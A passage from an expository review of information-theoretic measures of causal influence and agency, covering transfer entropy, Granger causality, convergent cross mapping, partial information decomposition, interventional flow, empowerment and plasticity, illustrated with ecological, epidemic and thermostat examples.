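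X affects Y at every step, but an observer who knows the equations can predict Y perfectly from Y's record alone. Moving the second equation back one step and rearranging it gives the earlier value of X:

Xₜ₋₁ = (3.5 − 3.5Yₜ₋₁ − Yₜ/Yₜ₋₁) / 0.1.

The first equation then gives Xₜ, and the second gives Yₜ₊₁, so the last two values of Y determine the next one exactly. Adding X's record cannot improve the forecast, so transfer entropy from X to Y is zero when it includes two or more steps of Y's history. Linear forecasts cannot reproduce this calculation exactly, and Sugihara and colleagues report that Granger's test gives ambiguous results for this system.

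Random disturbances weaken the objection. Because the formula for X divides by 0.1, a random change of 0.01 in the ratio Yₜ/Yₜ₋₁ shifts the recovered value of X by 0.1, which is large for a population that stays between 0 and 1. X's record then contains information that Y's does not, and it can improve the forecast again. Sugihara and colleagues argue that the problem also affects noisy systems if they are partly deterministic. *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions* (Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues, 2026) calls the matter controversial and cites work by Barraquand and colleagues in which Granger's test and the alternative from Sugihara's group often agreed on ecological data.

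### Convergent cross mapping

That alternative, convergent cross mapping, uses the overlap that defeats Granger's test. If X affects Y, then Y's history should contain information about X, so the investigator tries to estimate the supposed cause from the supposed effect. To test whether sea temperature affects sardines, an investigator with yearly records would take these steps:

1. Describe each year by the sardine catch in that year and in the years just before it. With E catches in each description, every year becomes a point in a space of E dimensions.
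2. For a given year, find the E + 1 other years whose points are closest. These are the years with the most similar recent catches.
3. Average the sea temperatures of those years, giving closer points more weight. The weight is proportional to exp(−d/d₁), where d is the distance to the point and d₁ is the distance to the closest one.
4. Repeat this for every year and calculate the correlation between the estimated and actual temperatures. This correlation is the cross-map skill.
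5. Repeat the whole procedure with larger and larger samples of years. If the skill rises and then levels off, conclude that temperature affects sardines.

The method's mathematical basis is Takens' theorem, under which enough past values of one variable can identify the state of an entire deterministic system. A longer record contains closer matches to each year, so the estimates improve, and this rise in skill is the "convergence" in the method's name. Sugihara and colleagues argue that a correlation without a causal link may give some skill, but that the skill will not keep rising as the record grows.

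In a one-way relationship, investigators can recover only the cause, using the effect's record. If the 0.02 in the first equation becomes zero, Y no longer affects X, and recovering Y from X's record would mean dividing by zero. Investigators can therefore learn something about the weather from fish catches, but they cannot learn the state of the fish from a weather record. An exception is when the driver is so strong that the driven variable tracks it. Each series can then be recovered from the other, so Sugihara and colleagues warn investigators to rule out such strong forcing before concluding that influence runs both ways.

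The method recovered every link in a simulation of five species and found no false ones. It also gave plausible results for a laboratory culture of the single-celled predator *Didinium* and its single-celled prey *Paramecium*. It found influence in both directions, with the predator's effect on the prey stronger than the reverse.

### Sardines, anchovies and sea temperature

In twentieth-century California, sardine catches peaked when anchovy catches were low, and vice versa. Some biologists thought the two species competed, while others thought they responded differently to the same changes in climate. Correlations did not settle the question. Fish scales in seabed sediments gave a much longer record, in which the negative correlation between the species disappeared. An earlier study had linked sardine numbers to sea temperature, but that relationship vanished when researchers added data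 from 1992 to 2009.

Sugihara and colleagues applied convergent cross mapping to sardine and anchovy catches and to temperatures measured at two California piers. They found no significant signal between the two species. Both catch records contained information about temperature, but the temperature records contained none about either fish. They concluded that the species do not interact and that temperature, or something that varies with it, weakly affects both.

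The one-way result for temperature is reassuring, because fish cannot noticeably warm or cool the sea. The conclusion that the species do not interact is less secure, because the records covered only about 60 years and the method could have missed weak competition. Catches also depend on how much people fish, although Sugihara and colleagues report supporting evidence from non-fishery data.

### Simulated epidemics with a shared season

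Cobey and Baskerville (2016), in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, tested the method on simulated epidemics of two strains of a disease. Both strains spread more easily at the same time of year. In some simulations, infection with strain 2 gave people immunity to strain 1, but strain 1 never affected strain 2. Cobey and Baskerville ran each combination of settings 100 times and gave the method 1,000 years of error-free monthly case counts.

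When neither strain affected the other, the original test always falsely detected an influence of strain 2 on strain 1, because both strains followed the same yearly cycle. The recent history of one strain indicates the time of year, which in turn indicates the usual level of the other. A longer record improves this estimate, so prediction skill rises as it would with a real influence. Sugihara and colleagues had warned about strong forcing, but false links also appeared without seasons, because random disturbances alone can set off similar cycles in both strains.

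Cobey and Baskerville also tested two remedies that others had proposed. The first, which uses surrogates that keep the average seasonal pattern and shuffle the departures from it, still gave many false positives. The second uses time order. If X affects Y, then Y's history should estimate past values of X better than present or future ones. This rule produced far fewer false links, though it missed some weak interactions and did worse with strong random disturbances. For identical strains without a shared season, it gave false positives in about 5 to 24 per cent of tests on 100-year monthly records, depending on how similar the random disturbances to the two strains were.

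The improved rule still assumes that the system does not change. With strain 1's transmission rate fixed at 0.30, the rule missed 5 of 100 real links and reported no false ones. With the rate fixed at 0.32, it missed 12 and reported one false link. When the rate rose slowly from 0.30 to 0.32 over 100 years, it missed 29 and reported 44 false links.

The results on real records were inconsistent. Cobey and Baskerville applied the improved rule to weekly cases of six childhood infections in New York and Chicago in the first half of the twentieth century. Among the 30 ordered pairs of infections, they found six significant links in New York and two in Chicago, with none in common. When they used a different method to reconstruct the system's states, only one of the eight links reappeared in the same city. They concluded that the links were untrustworthy.

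### A comparison on influenza and RSV

Kramer and colleagues compared several methods on the same simulated data. Each simulation covered ten years of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another winter infection. Infection with either virus changed the risk of catching the other in 1,500 simulations, but not in another 300. They gave the Granger and transfer entropy calculations the exact seasonal pattern that drove both viruses, which no investigator would have for a real epidemic.

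They also tested generalized additive models, a form of regression with flexible curves. They used the models to estimate each virus's usual yearly pattern, then checked whether departures from those patterns were correlated. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how much a positive result should multiply the odds that the viruses interact.

| Method | Real interactions detected | Absent interactions correctly rejected | Effect of a positive result on the odds |
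|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized additive models | 85.2% | 72.5% | × 3.1 |
| Transfer entropy | 92.1% | 33.3% | × 1.4 |
| Granger causality | 80.6% | 31.0% | × 1.2 |
| Convergent cross mapping | 72.1% | 33.1% | × 1.1 |

Transfer entropy detected the most real interactions, but it also reported interactions in two-thirds of the cases where none existed. A positive result from any of the three causal methods is therefore weak evidence of an interaction. The regression did better but cannot show direction. The main simulations could not test direction, because the two viruses always affected each other equally. Kramer and colleagues cite earlier work by Randuineau in which neither Granger causality nor transfer entropy correctly identified the direction of one-way interactions.

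Adjusting for the season reduced false positives but left many. One likely reason is that case counts do not include the number of people still susceptible to each virus, which strongly affects how it spreads. Extending the data to 20 years made little difference to most methods, perhaps because each new season resembles earlier ones. For convergent cross mapping with seasonal surrogates, the extra decade made it almost impossible to recognise that two viruses did not interact.

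Kramer and colleagues also analysed real data on influenza and RSV from Hong Kong and Canada, where their earlier model of how the viruses spread had indicated that each suppresses the other. Granger causality and transfer entropy both detected an effect of influenza on RSV in both places, but usually missed the reverse effect. The estimated effect of influenza on RSV was stronger in Canada using Granger causality, but stronger in Hong Kong using transfer entropy.

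## When does a positive or zero value misstate the causal influence?

Transfer entropy and directed information measure prediction, so they can misstate causal influence even without the errors that come from short samples. Three systems built from fair coin tosses, in which every value is exact, show how far prediction and causal influence can differ.

### A common driver that reaches one series first

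Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every minute and sends each result to two displays. Display X shows it after one minute and display Y after two. If Z is the series of tosses, then Xₜ = Zₜ₋₁ and Yₜ = Zₜ₋₂. Y always shows what X showed a minute earlier, and Y's own past gives no information about its next value. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit per step from X to Y, the maximum for a binary series, and zero from Y to X. The directed information rates equal the transfer entropies in both directions.

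Setting X by hand would have no effect on Y, which would go on showing the tosses, but an observer who saw only the displays might conclude that X completely controls Y. More data would not correct this mistake, since the value of 1 bit is correct as a measure of prediction.

Conditioning on the tosses removes the false influence if the history of Z is long enough. Y's next value is the toss from two steps before it, so conditioning on only the latest toss leaves the false influence at one full bit.

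Even a complete record of Z may not reveal the mechanism. Suppose Y instead copies X, so that each toss passes from Z to X and then to Y. All three records are the same as before, and the transfer entropy from X to Y, conditioned on Z, is again zero. This time the zero is misleading, because X fully determines Y.

Random errors in X can distinguish a common driver from copying. If display X shows the wrong face 10 per cent of the time and the tosses drive both X and Y, the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits, and conditioning on the tosses reduces it to zero. If Y copies X instead, the transfer entropy is 1 bit, and conditioning on the tosses reduces it only to 0.469 bits, because Y repeats X's errors and the tosses do not predict them.

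### Sources that matter only in combination

In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) used two other systems to argue that transfer entropy does not measure the flow of information. Both systems use the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

In one system, X is a series of fair coin tosses, Y starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ⊕ Yₜ₋₁. A lamp with a push button works this way if X records whether someone pressed the button and Y whether the lamp is on. Y's past alone gives no information about its next value, but the pasts of X and Y together determine it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit.

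The calculation can also start with X's past, the record of button presses. That record alone gives no information about whether the lamp is on, because the lamp's starting state is unknown. Adding Y's past then provides the whole bit. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to neither series alone, and that it is wrong to attribute it to X, as transfer entropy does. They define information flow from X to Y as information in Y whose cause lies solely in X's past, so the flow here is zero.

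Transfer entropy still correctly indicates that X influences Y, since every press changes the lamp. The dispute is over how much of the information to credit to X, and the answer can depend on a single bit, the lamp's initial state. If the observer knew that the lamp was off at the start, the record of presses alone would give its state at every later time, and all of the information could be credited to X.

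The other system has two independent sources, X and Z, both series of fair coin tosses, and Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ⊕ Zₜ₋₁. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end is an example. Neither switch's position alone gives any information about the lamp, so the transfer entropy from X to Y and the transfer entropy from Z to Y are both zero. Each rises to 1 bit when conditioned on the other source. These two bits are not separate contributions, because Yₜ has only 1 bit of entropy.

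A network map based on pairs would therefore show three unconnected points. James and colleagues suggest using hypergraphs, in which one link can join three or more series. Hypergraphs require a larger search. Kirkley's 18 air-quality stations, for example, form 2,448 combinations of one target with two sources, eight times the number of ordered pairs.

The exact zeros also depend on fair tosses. If Z is 1 only 10 per cent of the time, X alone predicts Y with 90 per cent accuracy, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 0.531 bits. The transfer entropy from Z to Y stays at zero as long as X is fair. Such a balance may be rare in nature, but people create it deliberately when they encrypt a message with a random key, so that the coded message gives no information about the original to anyone without the key.

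### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, describes these cases by dividing the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. Two parts are any unique information that each source gives and the other lacks, the third is redundant information, which is available from either source, and the fourth is synergy, which is available only from both together. Two thermometers with identical readings are fully redundant, while the two staircase switches are fully synergistic.

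If U₁ and U₂ are the unique parts, R the redundancy and S the synergy, then

I(X,Z;Y) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S,

I(X;Y) = U₁ + R,

I(Z;Y) = U₂ + R.

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is what X adds once Z is known, which is the first line minus the third:

I(X;Y|Z) = U₁ + S.

Conditioning on Z therefore removes the redundancy and adds the synergy, so it can increase or decrease the shared information, although people often describe it as subtracting Z's influence.

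In transfer entropy from X to Y, the two sources are X's past and Y's own past. Transfer entropy is therefore the unique information from X's past plus the synergy between the two pasts. For the push-button lamp, all of it is synergy. The unconditioned mutual information between X's past and Y's present is the unique information plus the redundancy.

Synergy can arise from simple addition as well as from exclusive-or. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, found it in linear Gaussian systems, where Granger causality is supposed to work best. Suppose a target is the sum of two independent sources and some noise, each with variance 1. The transfer entropy from either source is 0.292 bits, but it rises to 0.5 bits when the other source is known. Part of this increase comes from the logarithm used to measure information in bits. Each source removes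 the same amount of variance whether or not the other is known, but the logarithm converts these equal reductions into different amounts of information.

The three equations do not determine the four parts, so the decomposition needs a further rule, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about each outcome of the target, averaged over outcomes. Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013), in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, describe the main objection. If two sources are independent coin tosses and the target is a copy of both, each source gives one bit about the target, but they are different bits. The rule compares only amounts, so it counts one bit as redundant. Other researchers responded by requiring that redundancy in this case equal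 the mutual information between the sources, which is zero, and proposed new measures that satisfy this requirement.

Barrett showed that three of the proposed definitions agree when the target is a single Gaussian variable. All three set the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. The result is still hard to accept as an account of what each source contributed. In the example with two equal sources, it gives 0.292 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information from either source, even though the sources are independent.

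Choosing a different formula may not remove the difficulty. According to *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), some basic properties that researchers want from a decomposition cannot in general all hold at once. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) identifies another inconsistency, concerning subsystems.

### Intrinsic flow

*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) avoids the decomposition by using an idea from cryptography. It defines intrinsic flow from X to Y as the rate at which one person who sees X's past and another who sees Y's present could agree on a key that stays secret from an eavesdropper who sees Y's past. The key must be secret because information the eavesdropper could reconstruct did not come from X alone.

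The key rate is hard to calculate, so the investigator uses an upper limit on it, the intrinsic mutual information. The investigator replaces Y's past with a randomly altered version, calculates the mutual information between X's past and Y's present conditional on that version, and searches for the alteration that makes this value smallest. The smallest value is the intrinsic flow, and transfer entropy minus the intrinsic flow is the synergistic flow. For the push-button lamp, erasing Y's past reduces the intrinsic flow to zero, so the synergistic flow is 1 bit.

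The calculation gives only an upper limit, so the true key rate may be lower. The search is difficult for continuous data, and the result does not meet the requirements for unique information in the decomposition. With a fixed amount of data, tests based on intrinsic flow give more false positives than tests based on transfer entropy. James and colleagues therefore recommend using transfer entropy to test whether a flow exists and intrinsic flow to measure its size.

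Intrinsic flow does not solve the problem of a hidden common driver. It is 1 bit from X to Y for the two displays, because Y's past contains nothing that an eavesdropper could use. Using daily price movements from 2000 to 2008, James and colleagues found a significant intrinsic flow from the S&P 500 index to 80 of the 252 member stocks they studied, and none from any stock to the index. The index is an average calculated from stock prices, so it could influence them only through people who react to it. A common driver, such as news that affects most stocks at once and others a day later, could produce the same pattern.

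### Information flow under intervention

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replaced observation with intervention. They compare their approach to putting dye in a river to trace where the water goes. Their interventional information flow uses the probabilities of Y after someone sets X, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as p(y|do(x)). When the experimenter sets only X, the formula is

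Flow(X→Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / p*(y) ],

where p*(y) is the average of p(y|do(x)) over the values of X, weighted by how often each occurs. The flow is zero if setting X makes no difference to Y.

For the two displays, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Y follows the tosses whichever value X is set to, so p(y|do(x)) is always 1/2. The average p*(y) is also 1/2, so the ratio is 1 and the flow from X to Y is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Setting the toss Z instead determines Y two steps later, so p(y|do(z)) is 1 for the matching value. The average is still 1/2, which makes the flow from Z to Y log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If Y copied X, the records would be identical, but the flow from X to Y would be 1 bit rather than 0, so the measure distinguishes the two systems.

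Ay and Polani give another pair of systems that produce the same records but have different information flows. In the first, two machines start with different bits, and at each step each copies the other without error. Both alternate between 0 and 1, so each machine's own past predicts it perfectly and the transfer entropy is zero, although the information flow is 1 bit in each direction. In the second, each machine inverts its own previous bit, so the records are the same but the information flow between the machines is zero.

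The experimenter can also set other variables, and this choice affects the result. The table shows the values for four systems, in bits.

| System | Transfer entropy, X to Y | Flow when only X is set | Flow when Y's other causes are also set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two displays with a common driver | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Push-button lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Staircase lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Machines copying each other | 0 | 1 | 1 |

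An experimenter who sets only X misses its influence on both lamps, because the result of a press or a switch depends on something that varies at random. Influences along two routes can also cancel. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a node sends its bit to two others, and a fourth node takes the exclusive-or of their copies, which is always 0. Setting the first node doesn't change the output unless the experimenter also holds one of the routes fixed. A controller that offsets a disturbance cancels the disturbance's influence in a similar way.

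The formula weights each value of X by how often X naturally takes it, so the flow is zero if X never varies, even if changing X would change Y. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) proposes postulates for any measure of causal strength and argues that transfer entropy, directed information and Ay and Polani's flow all violate them in networks of no more than three variables. So intervention can show whether X affects Y, but there is still no accepted measure of the effect's strength.

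The main obstacle is obtaining the interventional probabilities. An investigator can find them by setting the variables, as developers can inside a neural network, or by using the system's rules if they are already known. Otherwise the investigator has to infer them from observation, which is possible only under certain conditions.

### When observation can replace intervention

*Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) uses directed information to state such conditions. It assumes that each variable depends on some of the earlier variables and on its own random disturbance, and that the disturbances are independent. Arrows from causes to effects then never form a closed loop, but feedback is allowed if each time step has its own variables.

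In this setting, the directed information from Y to X compares two predictions of Y: one from observing X, and one from setting it.

I(Y→X) = E log₂ [ p(Y|X) / p(Y|do(X)) ],

where E is the average over the values that occur naturally. When the sets X and Y together include every variable in the system, this is a generalisation of Massey's quantity.

To learn the effect of X on Y from observation, an investigator needs the directed information from Y to X to be zero. If X is a heater's output and Y is the room's temperature, this quantity reflects how the thermostat responds to temperature. If the heater responds to nothing in the room, and nothing else affects both its output and the temperature, an investigator can learn as much by observing the output as by setting it. With feedback, the observed relation between heat and temperature mixes the heater's effect with the thermostat's response.

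A common driver also makes the two predictions differ. For two variables with a common cause and no effect on each other, Raginsky's directed information is positive in both directions and equals their mutual information. For the displays, it is therefore 1 bit from Y to X, but Massey's sum, calculated from their records alone, is zero in that direction. An investigator who did not know about the tosses would conclude from this zero that the observed relation could be treated as causal. The condition works only if the network of arrows already includes the hidden driver.

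When the directed information from Y to X is not zero, other variables may make up for it. Raginsky restated Pearl's "back-door" criterion, a rule for choosing which variables to adjust for, in terms of directed information. If Z is a set of variables that X does not affect, then

p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|x,z) p(z), summed over the values z,

exactly when the directed information from Y to X, conditioned on Z, is zero. The investigator predicts Y separately for each value of Z and averages the predictions using the overall frequencies of Z.

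Suppose again that display X is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Y always equals the toss, whatever X shows. Tosses are 1 half the time, so the average is 1/2 for both values of X, and the investigator correctly finds no effect. If X is never wrong, the record contains no case in which X differs from the toss, so p(y|x,z) is unknown for half of the combinations of X and the toss, and the calculation fails. This is why a perfect record could not distinguish a common driver from a chain of copies.

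*An Information Theoretic Measure of Judea Pearl's Identifiability and Causal Influence* (2013) presents a rival measure and objects that Raginsky's rules are less general than Pearl's and have "very little to say about identifiability", the question of when observations are enough to determine an effect. The back-door criterion is indeed only one of several ways to answer that question. Raginsky's paper describes itself as mostly expository. It starts from a known network of causes, whereas neuroscientists and ecologists usually apply transfer entropy to discover that network.

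In *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi also faults these measures for neglecting the difference between inference and influence, but suggests that Raginsky's approach might explain when it helps to control for an imperfect proxy, a variable that only partly records the real driver. In the example of the two displays, if an investigator has a record of the tosses that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, conditioning on it reduces the false transfer only from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. Unlimited data would make the remaining influence look certain.

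### The defence of transfer entropy as prediction

Lizier and Prokopenko argue that none of this is a flaw in transfer entropy when it is used to measure prediction. They illustrate the difference between prediction and causal influence with a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together. Under their rule, each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The row settles into a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders move across it.

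Each background cell goes through a regular cycle, so its own past predicts it almost perfectly and transfer entropy is close to zero. But changing a neighbour's state would still change the cell, and interventional flow is about as strong there as in the gliders. Transfer entropy is high in the gliders, where a neighbour's state provides information missing from the cell's own past. Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct. Interventional flow shows which cells affect which, while transfer entropy shows where the system transmits new information.

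They also found a setting in which the two measures nearly agree. Averaged over the automaton, the interventional flow from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy with 16 steps of the target's history was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when they also conditioned on the target's other neighbour. When they kept that conditioning but used one step of history, it rose to 0.521 bits. To approximate a causal effect, they advise conditioning on all the other causes and including the target's own past only as far back as it directly affects the next value.

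For the machines that copied each other with errors, the one-step transfer entropies of 0.531 and 0.278 bits were too high as measures of prediction, but they exactly equal the interventional flows. Using a longer history corrects the measure of prediction but understates the causal effect, so no single history length can measure both correctly.

The approximation depends on knowing the other causes. When Lizier and Prokopenko measured transfer entropy from a cell two places away, which cannot affect the target in one step, the pattern looked much like the one for the adjacent cell, which is a real cause. They do not regard this as a fault in the measure. They think investigators should first establish which variables are causes, by intervention if possible, and only then use transfer entropy to study what passes between them. On this view, investigators should not interpret the bit between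 the two displays as transfer. In their 2016 critique, James and colleagues likewise accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to treating it as a flow.

Lizier and Prokopenko suggest that investigators who cannot intervene build the set of causes one source at a time, adding whichever has the most significant transfer entropy given those already chosen. They did not test this procedure, and it would fail at the first step for the staircase lamp, because neither switch has any transfer entropy to the lamp until the other is in the set.

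## How has agency been defined through information flow?

Proposals to define agency, or a precondition for it, by information flow measure different flows. A small model of a thermostat and a room shows what most of these proposals imply.

Each minute, the thermostat turns the heater on or off, and a sensor then reports whether the room is cold or warm. The room retains no heat between minutes. It ends each minute warm if the heater was on and cold if it was off, except that draughts and sunshine reverse the result 10 per cent of the time. A working thermostat turns the heater on after a cold reading and off after a warm one, so the temperature keeps crossing the set value. In the formulas, the action Aₜ is the heater setting in minute t, and the observation Oₜ is the reading that follows.

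### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much influence an agent has over what it will later observe. It is the largest amount of information that a sequence of n actions, planned in advance, can carry to the observation after the last one:

Empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; Oₙ),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions for the sequence of actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about, as Csaky shows in *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026). A heater with eight settings that lead to eight distinguishable temperatures gives 3 bits. In the model, draughts and sunshine reduce the value from 1 bit to 0.531 bits, which a controller reaches by choosing on or off with the toss of a fair coin.

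A plan made in advance cannot respond to observations along the way. In a 2011 doctoral thesis, Philippe Capdepuy allowed the agent to respond, and replaced mutual information with directed information so that feedback would not inflate the result:

Empowerment = max I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ).

The maximum is now over all rules for choosing each action from the history so far. This version counts every observation, not just the last, so the model gives 0.531n bits over n minutes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses this form to measure a person's influence in an environment shared with a robot, because the person can see what is happening while acting.

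Both formulas measure the flow a system could produce, which may be very different from the flow it does produce. Capdepuy wrote that in empowerment "the actual controller of the agent is not considered". *Goal Revelation* likewise treats the maximising behaviour as a way to score a situation, not as a forecast of what the person will do. In the model, a working thermostat, one wired in reverse and one stuck on all have an empowerment of 0.531 bits per minute. The maximum is taken over every controller that could operate the heater, so the value depends on the heater and the room, not on what the thermostat does.

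Empowerment also does not depend on whether an agent's influence is useful. Suppose the thermostat has a display that can show any of 16 symbols, and can read the display back. This adds 4 bits per minute to its empowerment without affecting the temperature. Csaky proved that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment while learning nothing about the hidden state of its environment. An agent can also identify that state perfectly with no empowerment. A program that only maximises empowerment may therefore work to control something useless, like the display.

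### Plasticity as the reverse flow

An agent is also open to influence from what it observes. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this capacity plasticity and measure it by the directed information from observations to actions. They wanted to measure it over any period of an agent's life, but Massey's sum starts at the beginning of both records and ends at the same step in each. They therefore defined a generalized directed information between any stretch of one series, from step a to step b, and any stretch of the other, from step c to step d:

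I(X[a:b] → Y[c:d]) = Σᵢ I(X[a:min(b,i)]; Yᵢ | X[1:a−1], Y[1:i−1]),

with i running from the larger of a and c up to d. With this formula, an investigator could ask how much Monday's temperature readings influenced Wednesday's heating. The formula conditions on everything in X before step a, so it does not credit Monday's readings with information that Sunday's already gave. If both stretches cover the whole record, the result is Massey's directed information.

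The plasticity of an agent is then

Plasticity = max I(O[a:b] → A[c:d]),

where the maximum is over a chosen set of environments. If the set contains only the agent's actual environment, the formula gives the flow that really occurs. Abel and colleagues define empowerment in the same way, with the flow reversed and the maximum over a set of agents. If that set contains only one agent, its empowerment is also an actual flow.

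Under these definitions, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. This mirror result follows from defining an agent as any rule that turns a history into an action, and an environment as any rule that turns a history into an observation. Swapping "action" and "observation" turns one definition into the other. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob. Each player's actions are the other's observations, so Bob's influence on Alice, which is his empowerment, equals Alice's openness to Bob, which is her plasticity.

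They also extended Massey's conservation law to arbitrary stretches. The flows in the two directions add up to a conditional mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of either stretch. The sum of plasticity and empowerment is therefore at most the number of steps in the observation stretch times log₂ of the number of possible observations, or the same product for actions if that is smaller. (The published formula counts b − a steps in a stretch that has b − a + 1, so it would wrongly set a limit of zero for a single step.)

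Abel and colleagues interpret this limit as a tension between the two capacities. In their example, a mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. A coin toss controls the light at one end of the corridor, so the mouse can only watch it, while at the other end the lever controls the light completely and the mouse learns nothing new. In the rooms between, more of one flow means less of the other. But the limit applies only to flows between the same two stretches of time, and a system below the limit can increase both flows at once.

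Csaky describes the limit in physical terms. If everything that passes between an agent and its environment goes through an interface that can carry b bits in total, the flows in the two directions cannot add up to more than b bits. A narrow interface that carries a lot of influence outward therefore can carry little evidence inward.

### Testing the two-flow criterion

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both non-zero, and leave a full analysis for later work. The table gives the actual flows for five thermostats in the model room, in bits per minute after the first minute. The thermostat with a loose wire does the opposite of what it should 20 per cent of the time.

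| Thermostat | Empowerment (settings to readings) | Plasticity (readings to settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 0.469 |
| Wired in reverse | 0 | 0.469 |
| Loose wire | 0.358 | 0.105 |
| Ignores readings, tosses a coin | 0.531 | 0 |
| Stuck on | 0 | 0 |

Only the thermostat with the loose wire meets the criterion. The working thermostat fails because it follows its rule exactly, so an observer who knows the past readings already knows the heater setting, and the setting doesn't help predict the next reading. The heater still warms the room, and an experimenter who switched it by hand would find an interventional flow of 0.531 bits. The loose wire makes the settings partly unpredictable, and the measure counts that unpredictability as influence. The flows in that row are the same as those between the two copying machines, so both machines would also be agents.

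The same problem arises in the other direction when the environment is deterministic. Abel and colleagues point out that every agent in such an environment has zero plasticity. In a house without draughts or sunshine, the heater record already determines the readings, so the readings give no further information about the thermostat's next setting, even though the thermostat responds to every one. They accept that this may seem puzzling, but answer that such an environment could not have turned out differently, so the agent has nothing to adapt to. They also suggest measuring the information flow from observations to an agent's internal state. A deterministic environment can look unpredictable to an agent with limited memory.

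Using potential flows avoids the zero for the working thermostat. Its empowerment, maximized over all controllers, is 0.531 bits, and its plasticity is at least 0.469 bits, the value in the model room. But the thermostat wired in reverse now meets the criterion too, with the same values, even though it drives the temperature away from the set value.

The room qualifies as an agent whenever the thermostat does, by the mirror result. The readings influence the heater and the heater influences the readings, so both flows are non-zero from either side. The symmetry also holds for potential flows, as long as each maximum covers the same alternatives from both sides. This is reasonable for two poker players, but for a thermostat and a room it means that the criterion detects an exchange of information without showing which party, if either, is pursuing a goal.

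### Reacting without control

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, developed a method for finding the behaviour with the most plasticity and tried it on a system with two states and two actions. The action determines the next state in state 1 but makes no difference in state 0. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and they searched all policies by varying these probabilities in steps of 0.01.

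The most plastic policy always takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1. Lucas and Precup report that it has a plasticity of about 0.92 bits and an empowerment of zero. Its empowerment is zero because, as with the working thermostat, anyone who knows the state knows the action. The policy with the most empowerment is partly random. In state 0 it chooses either action with equal probability, and in state 1 it takes action 0 a third of the time.

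The 0.92 bits matches the entropy of a single action and is probably too high for Massey's measure. If state 0 is followed by each state with probability one half, conditioning on earlier actions reduces the value to 0.67 bits per step and leaves the zero unchanged.

A larger test had a noisy room, where every action moved the agent to a random square, and an orderly room, where it could go wherever it chose. The agent with the plasticity-maximising policy headed for the noisy room. It could control nothing there, but the unpredictable squares gave it the most to react to.

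The working thermostat has a plasticity of 0.469 bits per minute, but its rule never changes, so high plasticity is not evidence of learning. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) recommends reporting plasticity alongside a direct measure of learning, such as the size of the change in the agent's internal parameters.

### Autonomy as self-prediction

Another approach looks at how much a system's own past shapes its future. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed two conditions for autonomy, which Biehl describes in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018): the environment must not fully determine the system's next state, and the system's present state must influence its next one.

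Anil Seth turned a similar idea into a statistic in 2010 by reversing Granger's test. The restricted forecast of a system X uses only the past of its surroundings, and the full forecast adds X's own past:

Autonomy of X = ln [ error variance of the restricted forecast / error variance of the full forecast ].

The value is zero when a system's surroundings fully explain its behavior, provided some random error remains in the forecast. It is also zero for a random-number generator, because each number is independent of the earlier ones. This is an advantage over actual empowerment, which was highest for the thermostat that tossed a coin.

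The thermostat with the loose wire has zero autonomy on this measure. Its next setting depends only on the latest reading and a new random error, so its earlier settings do not improve the forecast. A room that holds heat has more autonomy. Suppose the room keeps 80 per cent of any departure from its usual temperature from one hour to the next, random disturbances with variance 1 change the temperature each hour, and the heater runs on a timetable. Forecasting the temperature from the heater record alone gives an error variance of 1/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.78. Adding the room's past temperatures reduces this to 1, so the room's autonomy is ln 2.78, or about 1.02.

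Seth's measure detects persistence, which living things share with anything that changes slowly. A cooling brick would therefore score well too.

### Information a system needs to persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, address this by asking which information helps a system to stay in existence. Their method has four steps:

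1. Divide the world into a system, X, and an environment, Y, and choose a period of time, ending at τ.
2. Choose a viability function, V, which scores how well the system has survived at time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, V = −H(X_τ), so a system that stays within a few of its possible states scores highly.
3. Scramble the information that the system has about its environment, let events take their course, and score the system again. The drop in V is the value of the information.
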